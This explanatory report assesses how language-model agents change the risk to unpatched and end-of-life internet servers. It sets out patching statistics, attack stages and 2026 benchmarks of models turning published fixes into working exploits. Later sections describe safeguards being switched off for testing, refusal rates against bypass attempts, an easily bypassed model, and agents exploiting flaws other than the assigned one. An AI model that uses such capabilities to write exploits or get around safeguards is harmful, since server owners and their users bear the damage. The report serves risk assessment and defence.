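# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Risk of Running Old, Unpatched Internet Servers

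## How does an old server on the internet get broken into?

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers, for example by sending a web page or accepting an email. An internet-facing server is one that anyone on the public internet can reach. Most of these servers run software that their owners did not write, and that software contains mistakes. When the software's makers learn of a mistake that affects security, they usually publish a correction, called a patch, which each owner has to install. Many owners install patches late or never, and some run software whose makers no longer publish them.

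Criminals and spies were breaking into old servers long before AI could help them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now find security flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out parts of an attack. How much this adds to the risk depends on what an attacker has to do to break into an old server and which steps used to be difficult.

### Unpatched and end of life

An unpatched server is missing an available fix that its owner could install now. A server at end of life runs software for which the maker no longer issues security fixes. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, the US federal police and the British cybersecurity centre, describes end of support as the point when the manufacturer no longer monitors the product for defects or supplies patches. The loss of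 monitoring is easy to overlook, but without it the owner may never hear of a flaw.

Many organisations run Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, on their own machines. Regular support for the 2016 and 2019 versions ended on 14 October 2025. Two weeks later, BSI's *Microsoft Exchange* (2025), a warning from Germany's federal information security office, reported that 92% of about 33,000 Exchange servers in Germany with webmail reachable from the internet still ran version 2019 or older. The operators included hospitals, schools, law firms and town halls. Microsoft sold customers six months of extra updates and then six more, and SC Media's *Microsoft ends extended security updates for Exchange 2016 and 2019 in October* (2026) reported that Microsoft would not offer a third period.

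Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw on 11 August 2026, while paid updates for the old versions were still available. Three weeks later, *Závažná zranitelnost ohrožuje téměř 22 000 Microsoft Exchange serverů* (2026), a notice from the Czech national incident response team, CSIRT.CZ, put the number of reachable servers still vulnerable at nearly 22,000. Owners of the current edition could install the fix, but owners of Exchange 2019 who had not paid for extra updates could not get it. Since November, even paying does not help, according to Alaa's *Exchange 2016 and 2019 Now Permanently Vulnerable*, a trade-site article on that month's update. The old versions are becoming less common, though. *Exchange 2016/2019 ohne Updates*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, cites a newer BSI count that puts their share in Germany at 60%.

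Old software is just as common on ordinary websites. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026) reports that 70.5% of sites whose server language is known use the programming language PHP. Support for the last release of PHP 7 ended on 28 November 2022, according to PHP's *Unsupported Branches*. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of PHP versions for websites* (2026) still shows 26.1% of PHP sites on version 7 and 7.6% on version 5. About a third of PHP sites therefore run a version that the PHP project no longer supports, down from 47% a year earlier. That share excludes sites on the early releases of version 8, which have also reached end of life.

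A falling share of old versions need not mean that owners are updating their servers. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked for a year exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machine. Old versions became rarer mainly because new servers arrived with newer software while old ones disappeared. Among the addresses that stayed online throughout, at most 2.9% upgraded in place. Ollama is young software with a high turnover of users, so the figure may not carry over to company mail servers. It is still a reason for caution about any statistic that shows an apparent decline in old versions.

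### Why old servers stay in service

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviews the research and industry literature on why organisations leave known flaws open. The most obvious reason is a shortage of money, time and people, above all in small firms with no security staff. Many organisations also don't know what they own, so servers missing from their records go unpatched. Owners fear that an update will break something the business depends on, and patches do sometimes break things or fail to fix the flaw. Some systems cannot be patched because the maker no longer issues patches or because the equipment, such as a medical device, is too specialised.

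Nurse adds that some owners choose not to patch, betting that nobody will attack the flaw in their particular system. They are partly right, since attackers never use most registered vulnerabilities. Doing nothing can then look less risky than installing a patch that might take the system down. But the bet depends on attackers having limited time and skill, which cheap AI labour might change.

Even organisations that intend to patch are slow. Dissanayake et al. (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, examined 232 closed tasks from the patching log that two organisations kept for healthcare systems. They classed 132 as delayed and 57 as on time, and excluded the rest as duplicate, incomplete or irrelevant. The most common cause of delay was coordination, accounting for 24.9% of the reasons recorded. Patching usually means restarting a machine, and a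 hospital has to agree to the downtime. Staff often did not know who was responsible for the next step. Where an update depended on older software, removing that dependency could take several months.

Replacing a whole system raises the same difficulties and costs more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns technical staff that business units may resist replacing old systems and put availability ahead of security. The Strategist's *Legacy technology is a national security threat hiding in plain sight*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, blames ownership spread so widely that nobody has to decide. It cites a government report in which 59% of Australian federal bodies said legacy technology kept them from reaching a set level of basic security.

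### The Apache flaws of October 2021

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the owner did not allow. One well-documented case shows how such a mistake leads to a break-in and introduces most of the terms needed to describe one.

Apache HTTP Server is a free program that delivers web pages. A web server shares the contents of certain folders and is supposed to refuse requests for anything else on the machine. To do that, it first converts each requested address into a standard form and then checks where the address leads. Version 2.4.49, released on 16 September 2021, included a faulty change to the conversion step, so some addresses passed the check even though they led outside the shared folders. Through this kind of flaw, called a path traversal, a stranger could read files that the owner had never meant to publish.

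According to Apache's list of fixed vulnerabilities, an outside researcher working with the security team of cPanel, a hosting-software company, reported the flaw on 29 September. Apache added a fix to the source code on 1 October and released version 2.4.50 on 4 October. The flaw was labelled CVE-2021-41773. A CVE is a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-41773 (GCVE-0-2021-41773)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw, lists the affected version and includes a rating from CISA, which found that attackers were actively using the flaw and could automate the attack. CISA also keeps the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

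Until the report of 29 September this was a potential zero-day, which is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, or one that attackers use before a fix exists. When the fix was released on 4 October it became an n-day, which is a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but is still open on every machine whose owner has not installed it. The time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. This gap can be dangerous because the fix itself helps attackers locate the flaw. On 6 October, two days after the release, CISA's *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021) warned that attackers were already exploiting this vulnerability.

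The first fix was incomplete. Outsiders who reviewed the corrected code found another way around the check, with potentially worse consequences. *CVE-2021-42013* (Eissing, 2021), the project's advisory, explains that if a server also allowed scripts to run from the affected folders, an attacker could run their own programs on it over the network. This is called remote code execution, and it lets an attacker use the machine for almost anything, rather than only read its files. The developers released version 2.4.51 on 7 October, and anyone who had updated three days earlier had to update again.

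CISA wrote that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of an affected system, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) mentioned only the disclosure of information. Both could be right, because the outcome depended on each server's settings. Apache's standard configuration refuses access to everything outside the shared folders, and the attack failed where that setting was in place. The developers admitted in Openwall's *Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem* (2021), posted to a security mailing list, that they had not understood the full effect of their mistake at first. They also said that it affected far fewer installations than the media had suggested, since most of the Linux distributions they looked at shipped with the protective setting on.

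This flaw first appeared in Apache 2.4.49, so servers still running older versions did not have it, though they remained open to the flaws that 2.4.49 had fixed. Servers become more dangerous with age because known flaws accumulate in them, but whether a particular flaw applies depends on the server's version and settings.

An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, while a proof of concept only shows that someone can trigger the flaw. For the Apache file-reading flaw, the two were nearly the same, because a request that proved the flaw by fetching a forbidden file had already done the damage. Many flaws are harder to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether AI models could produce each for flaws in the Firefox browser. A proof of concept had to crash the vulnerable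 version but not the repaired one. An exploit also had to read a secret from a file that the browser's protections should have blocked. Turning a crash into an exploit like this has traditionally taken rare skill.

Attackers sometimes need to exploit several flaws in sequence, each giving the access that the next one requires. This is called an exploit chain. The Apache case did not involve a chain, because attackers could run code using a single flaw and a permissive setting. But a web server normally runs with limited rights, so an intruder who gets in through it may need a second flaw to take over the whole machine. Apache's records list such a flaw from 2019, which could give a web program the rights of an administrator. The developers fixed it long before they released version 2.4.49.

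### The stages of an attack

An attacker starts by finding targets, which has been quick and easy for years. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), researchers showed long ago how to scan all of IPv4, the older and still dominant system of internet addresses, in under an hour. Attackers can therefore find even small or obscure servers. Defenders scan the entire range too, and Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns owners about exposed machines, does so every day.

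The attacker then has to identify the software, and many servers send their version to anyone who connects. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* (2021), which the organisation still updates, bases most of its judgements on the version observed, and its list of flaws goes back to 2020. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of Chile's regulated operators, estimated from a sample of only 25 that about 23.5% of them had software that was out of support or had known flaws. It warned that this did not prove any given server exploitable, because some operators pay for extended support and some install fixes that leave the advertised version unchanged. As in the Apache case, whether an attack works can also depend on the server's settings, which an outsider often cannot see without trying the attack.

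Next, the attacker needs an exploit that works against that software. They may find one already published, buy one or write one. Xiao and colleagues say that a shortage of expertise used to hold back this step more than any other step.

To deliver the exploit, the attacker has to get it to the vulnerable program in a form that works there. A web application firewall, which blocks requests that resemble attacks before they reach the web server, may stop it. The exploit may also fail because a setting differs from what the attacker expected. If the owner has restricted access to known addresses, the attacker's request never reaches the program.

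Most of the harm comes after the break-in, when the intruder acts inside the network. The server itself may hold little of value, but CISA, the FBI and the NCSC describe unsupported devices as entry points into modern, supported systems. The BSI warns that a compromised Exchange server often leads quickly to the loss of the entire network, because many organisations put few barriers between their machines. Data theft, ransomware and weeks of lost production can follow.

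### Where an LLM agent could help the attacker

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next step, and it can repeat this many times without a person directing each move. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the model had only a text editor and a command line, which let it write a program, run it, see how it failed and try again. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the user has to do all of that work.

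An AI agent would add little to the search for targets, which ordinary software already completes in an hour. It could save more time in identification, which requires matching what a server reveals against a very long list of known flaws. The most obvious use for an agent is writing exploits, which is largely trial and error by experts. Delivering the exploit and working inside the network also require reading unfamiliar responses and adapting to them, which an agent with good enough judgement could do on many machines at once. An agent could also look for unreported flaws, which matters most for software whose maker will never fix them.

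NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, calls unsupported systems "easy targets". It also asserts that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, but gives no measurements. If unsupported systems were already easy targets, AI may have made little difference. But if many of them survived because attacking them took skilled work, their owners have lost a protection they may not have known they had. Which stage of a break-in used to protect the owner of an old server?

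## How dangerous was an unpatched server before AI could write exploits?

The lack of a working exploit protected many old servers. Once somebody published one, anyone could use a script to attack every vulnerable machine on the internet, without AI. Until then, attackers depended on the few people who could write one. Evidence from before 2025 gives a rough idea of how much protection that scarcity offered, and to whom.

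### Decoys on the open internet

In July and August 2021, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran 320 honeypots, which are decoy machines put online to record attacks. Each offered one of four common services: remote login, remote control of a Windows desktop, file sharing or a database. *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds* reports that attackers broke into 80% of the honeypots within 24 hours and all of them within a week. The first break-in took an average of about three hours for remote login and 41 hours for file sharing. One attacker got into 96% of the 80 database honeypots within 30 seconds.

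The team also tried blocking the addresses of known scanners on 48 decoys, but this made no significant difference. Attackers changed addresses too often, and 85% of the addresses appeared on only one day.

These decoys had deliberately weak passwords, so the experiment shows how fast attackers found a new machine and guessed its password. Unit 42 also drew a lesson about the speed of patching, but a server with strong passwords and an unpatched flaw might have lasted much longer.

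For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel monitored traffic to five million cloud addresses between March 2021 and March 2023, keeping each address for about ten minutes. Their machines accepted connections but sent nothing back. They found 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 vulnerabilities published during the study. About one address in fifty received such an attempt during its ten minutes. The machines ran none of the vulnerable software, so many attackers were probably trying addresses without checking what was there.

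Attacks on these new flaws came from only 3,600 of the 15 million addresses that contacted the machines. Pauley and colleagues infer that most of the other scanning was aimed at older flaws or at weaknesses such as reused passwords.

### How long an exploit took

Writing an exploit used to take an expert weeks. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study by the research institute RAND that found a median of 22 days. The paper describes each exploit as a one-off that depends on the details of a single flaw.

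Two well-known cases give a similar impression. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows machines in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, according to Xiao and colleagues. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. These intervals end when an attack began or an exploit was published, so neither measures how long the exploit took to write.

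A more ordinary example is PaperCut, a print-management program popular with schools. According to CISA's *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023), the maker released a fix in March 2023 and attacks began in mid-April. By early May, a ransomware gang was breaking into schools that had not installed the fix. The schools had a few weeks to act, but many organisations need longer than that to arrange a restart.

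The most cited figures come from the security company Mandiant. Its report *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 25 of them (42%) after a fix was available. They exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the fix and another 15% within the first month, which makes about 16 exploited within a month and about nine later. Xiao and colleagues cite the report as showing the reverse, that 16 of the 25 took a month or more to exploit. The real times may be even shorter than Mandiant reported, because it relied on the first publicly dated attack and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

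Attackers also seemed to be speeding up before language models could have helped much. The average time to exploit measured by Mandiant fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. This earlier fall makes it harder to attribute a later one to AI.

The average makes the change look larger than it was for a typical n-day. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 56% of the 2023 n-days within a month, which is no higher than the share in the 2018–19 study. But very long delays had become rarer. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the flaws took more than six months to be exploited, while in 2023 only two did. These samples are small, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* lists only 41 n-days for 2023. Some other flaws from that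 year may also have been first exploited after Mandiant finished counting.

### How many flaws attackers used

All these timings concern flaws that somebody did exploit, and attackers left most flaws alone. The best evidence comes from the data behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free model that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. Security companies and non-profits contribute records of attempted attacks from sensors around the world. The model learns which features of a flaw are associated with attacks, such as its age, the maker of the software and whether exploit code is public, and updates its estimate for every flaw daily.

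Jacobs and colleagues counted 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022. The sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 of them, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. The share was still about 6% in May 2024, according to *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) by Cyentia Institute, the research firm that runs the model. Half of the attacked flaws never showed up at more than 0.02% of the organisations with sensors, and fewer than 5% reached more than one organisation in ten.

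The sensors record attempts, whether or not they succeed. They detect attacks mostly by matching known patterns, so they can miss a new exploit or one that an intruder uses against a few chosen targets. More than a third of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue never appeared in the EPSS data. So the true share of flaws that attackers have used is probably somewhat higher than 6%, and the share that led to successful break-ins is unknown.

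An old server may have dozens of flaws, and an intruder needs only one that works, so the risk can be high even if each flaw is unlikely to be attacked. If a server had ten flaws drawn at random from the CVE list, and each had a 6% chance of being among those attacked, the chance that at least one was would be about 46%. With fifty flaws it would be about 95%. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, which real ones are not, and many flaws on the list are useless to someone attacking a server from outside.

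Attackers also kept using flaws many years after they became public. Cyentia Institute analysed 8.6 million observations, each recording that a specific flaw was attacked on a given day. In 38% of them, the flaw had been public for more than ten years, and in only about 6% for less than one year. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites evidence that attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

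Western cybersecurity agencies gave a different impression in their report on 2023, quoted in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024). They said that attackers had most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure and that the flaw's usefulness then declined. Both can be true, because an old exploit takes almost no effort to keep running, so the attempts continue even when few vulnerable machines remain. An owner who still has one of those machines faces the same attack as before.

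Old flaws sometimes drew new attacks. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, drew a burst of attacks when it became public in December 2021 and another nearly a year later. Pauley and colleagues suspect that attackers had moved on from prominent services to old and embedded systems that nobody had patched. Metrick and colleagues mention two flaws, from 2010 and 2012, that were first known to be exploited in 2019, so even seven years without a known attack on a flaw did not mean that unpatched servers were safe.

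### What a public exploit changed

Researchers have found public exploit code for only a small share of known flaws. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covered 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for only 4.1% within a year of publication. Where code did appear, the median delay was two days, but some code came so late that the mean was 91 days. A flaw that had gone two days without public code had only about a 2% chance of getting any within the year. Jacobs and colleagues, who also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and covered more years, found code for 24,133 flaws, or about 13% of their total.

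Pauley and colleagues studied 63 flaws and found that only 39% had a public exploit before the first attack they saw, so some attackers were able to act without one. Yet 95% of the individual attempts came after an exploit was published. This is partly because attacks can continue for years after an exploit appears, but it still fits a pattern in which a few capable attackers start early and many more follow once the code is public.

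Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers exploited within two days of exploit code becoming public. Several were in ordinary server software, including Drupal, which runs websites, and Confluence, which many companies use for internal documents.

BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop service of older Windows versions, came close to a natural experiment on the danger of leaving servers unpatched. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019, and many experts expected a repeat of WannaCry. Researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found more than 923,000 potentially vulnerable machines, according to BreachExchange's *First Cyber Attack ‘Mass Exploiting’ BlueKeep RDP Flaw Spotted in the Wild*. At least one other researcher wrote an exploit but didn't publish it, to keep it from criminals. Tech Monitor reported that decoys set up by another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, stayed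 "eerily quiet" for months.

On 6 September a public exploit appeared as an add-on to a standard security-testing tool. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) shows that crashes of the remote-desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day starting that day, probably because the exploit was unstable. Beaumont's first decoy crashed on 23 October, and within weeks all but one had crashed. The attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software. Marcus Hutchins, who analysed the crash, thought that a low-level attacker had probably used the public exploit without modifying it.

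Owners who had not patched therefore had nearly four months before a public exploit appeared, and almost seven more weeks before an attack reached the decoys. A lack of skilled exploit writers may not fully explain the delay. Hutchins also suggested that attackers were waiting for someone else to move first, since they might get only one chance to use the flaw on a large scale, and that making money from such an attack was difficult and risky.

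Publishing exploit code did not guarantee an attack either. Sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws, while 24,133 had public code, so at least about half of the flaws with code had no recorded attack. Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of its use, according to Help Net Security. An older study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), helps explain why. Flaws included in the attack kits that criminals sold each other had about a 76% chance of being attacked, but inclusion in a large public archive of exploit code was a much weaker sign that a flaw would be attacked. The kits mainly infected people's PCs, so the percentage may not apply to servers. Much of the code that researchers publish is only a proof of concept, which somebody still has to make reliable against real machines. A shortage of people with the skill to do this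 could therefore protect some owners even after code for their flaw was public.

### Were old servers already lost?

AI adds little to the danger for some neglected servers, because attackers could already break into them easily. A server with a guessable password might last a few hours, and patching would not have saved it. A server was similarly exposed if it ran popular software in a vulnerable configuration and a reliable exploit for one of its flaws was public, because scripts would try that exploit sooner or later, and probably many times.

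Even these owners may not have suffered all the harm an intruder could do. The BlueKeep attackers wanted processing power, and an intruder who used a company's server to mine cryptocurrency might never have read the files on it. Unit 42 describes rival groups removing each other's malware from a machine to have its resources to themselves. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers needed many victims to recover the cost of an exploit, and so could not afford to tailor the attack to each one.

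The sceptic's claim was wrong for servers whose known flaws had no reliable public exploit. Some of these ran less common software, which gave exploit writers fewer victims, and others could only be broken into by chaining several flaws. Most of the 923,000 machines open to BlueKeep were also in this group for nearly four months. Some well-funded attackers could have broken into these servers, but they had little reason to use a rare skill on a small firm's web server.

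EPSS data count flaws and attempts to exploit them, so they cannot show how many old servers belonged to this group. Owners could also easily fail to recognise that their server belonged to it, because they could credit years without a break-in to good security. In many cases, a public fix already revealed the flaw, and an attacker lacked only someone able to turn that fix into an exploit. This could be true even of a server at end of life, if its software shared the faulty code with a newer version that the maker still repaired.

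## Can AI turn a published fix into a working exploit?

A security fix changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the versions before and after can see where the mistake was. They must then work out what the mistake lets an attacker do and write code that exploits it, which used to take an expert days or weeks. In 2026 several research groups measured how much of this work language models can do without help.

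Triggering a flaw usually means crashing the program, which by itself may only interrupt a service for a while. Most models have failed to turn the crash into an exploit.

### Triggering the flaw

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. All 100 flaws came from a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating exploits, so somebody had already exploited each of them. For each flaw, the model received only the fix and a test machine running the version just before it. It crashed the vulnerable kernel in 56 cases. Attempts, including failed ones, took an average of 19 minutes and cost an average of $4. Further attempts raised the total to 64, where it stayed.

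Exploits for many of these flaws were already public when OpenAI trained the model, so it might have reproduced them from its training data. To check, Pu and colleagues compared flaws fixed before the training data ended with those fixed afterwards. The model triggered 34 of the 58 earlier flaws (59%) and 22 of the 42 later ones (52%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so memorization probably explains little of the model's success.

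The model did much worse with flaws that depend on the exact timing of events inside the kernel, triggering only 7 of 24. Vague descriptions of a fix offered only partial protection. In 13 cases the developers' note did not mention a flaw that anyone could trigger, but the model still triggered six of them.

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs scripts in web pages. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, triggered 14, the quickest in 12 minutes and all but one within 40. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered to the public, triggered 11, and the older Opus 4.5 triggered two. In a further test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

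A second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so the models had to work from the compiled program, which people find much harder than reading source code. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, triggered 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and two weaker models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, triggered 13 each.

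### Building the exploit

Mythos Preview's lead grew when the models had to turn crashes into exploits. It built working exploits for eight of the 18 Firefox flaws, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 had triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited only two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the other models exploited none.

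On Windows, Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave a user with few rights full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in usage fees, about $2,000 each. No other model produced one, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's worth of patches into working exploits in an afternoon. That conclusion goes further than their results, because Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in both tests.

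Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it fixes, and it had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". The full exploit is better evidence against the ratings than the crashes are, because Microsoft was estimating the likelihood of exploitation. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult. If so, owners who used them to decide which patches could wait were relying on a forecast of what human attackers would do.

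ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, more clearly shows the gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the program that runs scripts in Chrome. The test gives models the fix for each flaw and awards points for each step between reaching the faulty code and running their own code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that all the models could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of them, while no other model in the same set-up did so with any.

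For one of those flaws, the public exploits were unreliable, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Making such code reliable used to require a specialist, though one case isn't enough to tell how often a model could do this.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that several earlier tests were so easy for the best models that scores bunched near the maximum, making the models hard to tell apart. It concludes that, with harder tests included, Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

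*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, is the largest of the harder tests. It covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and, by default, does not see the fix, so the test measures exploitation alone. In the main experiment, the agents had one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, with the target's usual protections switched off.

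Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). The earlier GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and none of the other four models exceeded 15. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%. Wang and colleagues also tested two of the models for longer, at six hours per flaw. Mythos Preview's total rose to 204, while Opus 4.6 stayed at about 16.

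The models also succeeded on different flaws. Including the longer runs, at least one model exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, or 27%. An attacker with access to several models would therefore be able to exploit more flaws than any one model's score suggests.

GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per working exploit, counting failed attempts. The Windows exploits cost far more, but for those Mythos Preview had to start from the fix and get past Windows's protections.

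These scores leave out some successful break-ins. Mythos Preview took control of 69 more targets, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by using a different flaw from the one assigned. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw near the original one. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they were measuring how dangerous each particular flaw was. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked, and a neglected server usually has several.

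### With the usual defences on

Operating systems and browsers have protections that make a crash harder to exploit, for example by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Wang and colleagues turned these protections on and repeated the test for every flaw that a model had exploited.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off (of 898) | Still exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
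| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences, which most up-to-date machines already have, stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Across all 898 flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 17% to 5%.

An old server may lack some of the protections used in the test. The one that confines V8's memory has been on by default only since 2024, so software that includes an older copy of V8 may not have it. Other protections are much older, and many neglected servers will have those. The true figure for an old machine probably lies between the two columns, depending on what it runs and how old it is.

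### Newer models

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym with defences off, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4%.

These figures are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%, because OpenAI used a revised version of the test with 869 flaws and removed the time limit. Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 26%, twice what Wang and colleagues had measured. Astra's lead over Sol is more informative, because OpenAI tested both the same way.

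Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 22.0% in the same comparison. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cybersecurity, and attributes any cybersecurity skill it has to general improvement. If that is right, a company trying only to build a better programming assistant may also produce a model that is better at writing exploits.

Astra also achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench by running its own code in all 41 tasks, though not always through the assigned flaw. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this result may be inflated, because the model may have seen the old flaws in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data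 ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, while Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% under looser limits.

The lower score better indicates what Astra can do with a flaw announced this week. But a model's memory of old flaws is part of the danger to an old server, whose software may have dozens of flaws that researchers have discussed publicly for years. A model that has memorized how to exploit one of them doesn't need to work it out again. This applies less to obscure products, because models had little material about them to learn from.

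The newer models are also better at understanding programs without source code, which matters for commercial server software such as Exchange. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how 262 compiled programs operate. The programs come from privately developed software, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Astra fully solved 88.0% on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. The test does not involve writing exploits, but anyone starting from a fix to closed-source software has to do this kind of analysis first.

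### From the tests to an old server

The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping attackers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing. The filters blocked it before its first action in 88% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. The public version of Astra refuses to write even a proof of concept. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Further filters should catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

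Safeguards like these only restrain people who use the services that have them. In October 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had come close to Mythos Preview and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, had exploited only four of the flaws in ExploitGym. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3 came close to that level in less than five. The results for Mythos Preview are therefore a reasonable guide to what attackers may soon be able to do, even if the strongest models stay well guarded.

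Many of the flaws in these tests, including the Windows flaws and the Linux kernel flaws in ExploitGym, are useful only to an attacker who already has a foothold on the machine. An attacker could use them later in an exploit chain, for example to go from a web server's limited rights to full control. The tests therefore suggest that a break-in could become more damaging, but they do not show that an agent could get in from the internet.

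The Firefox results apply even less to a typical server. Xiao and colleagues tested the script engine by itself. The full browser confines that engine, so an attacker would normally need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The attacker also has to get the victim's browser to load a malicious page, and servers do not usually browse the web. V8 is more relevant to servers because it also powers Node.js, which many websites run on. But a website normally runs its owner's scripts, so a stranger has no easy way to supply one.

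The best match for internet servers is the group of 520 flaws in ordinary programs and libraries. It includes flaws in OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt connections. Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 with defences off and 25 with them on. These numbers may overstate the danger from remote attackers, because each test machine passed the agent's input straight to the vulnerable program. On a real server, the faulty code may sit behind a feature that the owner has turned off or a login page that the attacker can't get past.

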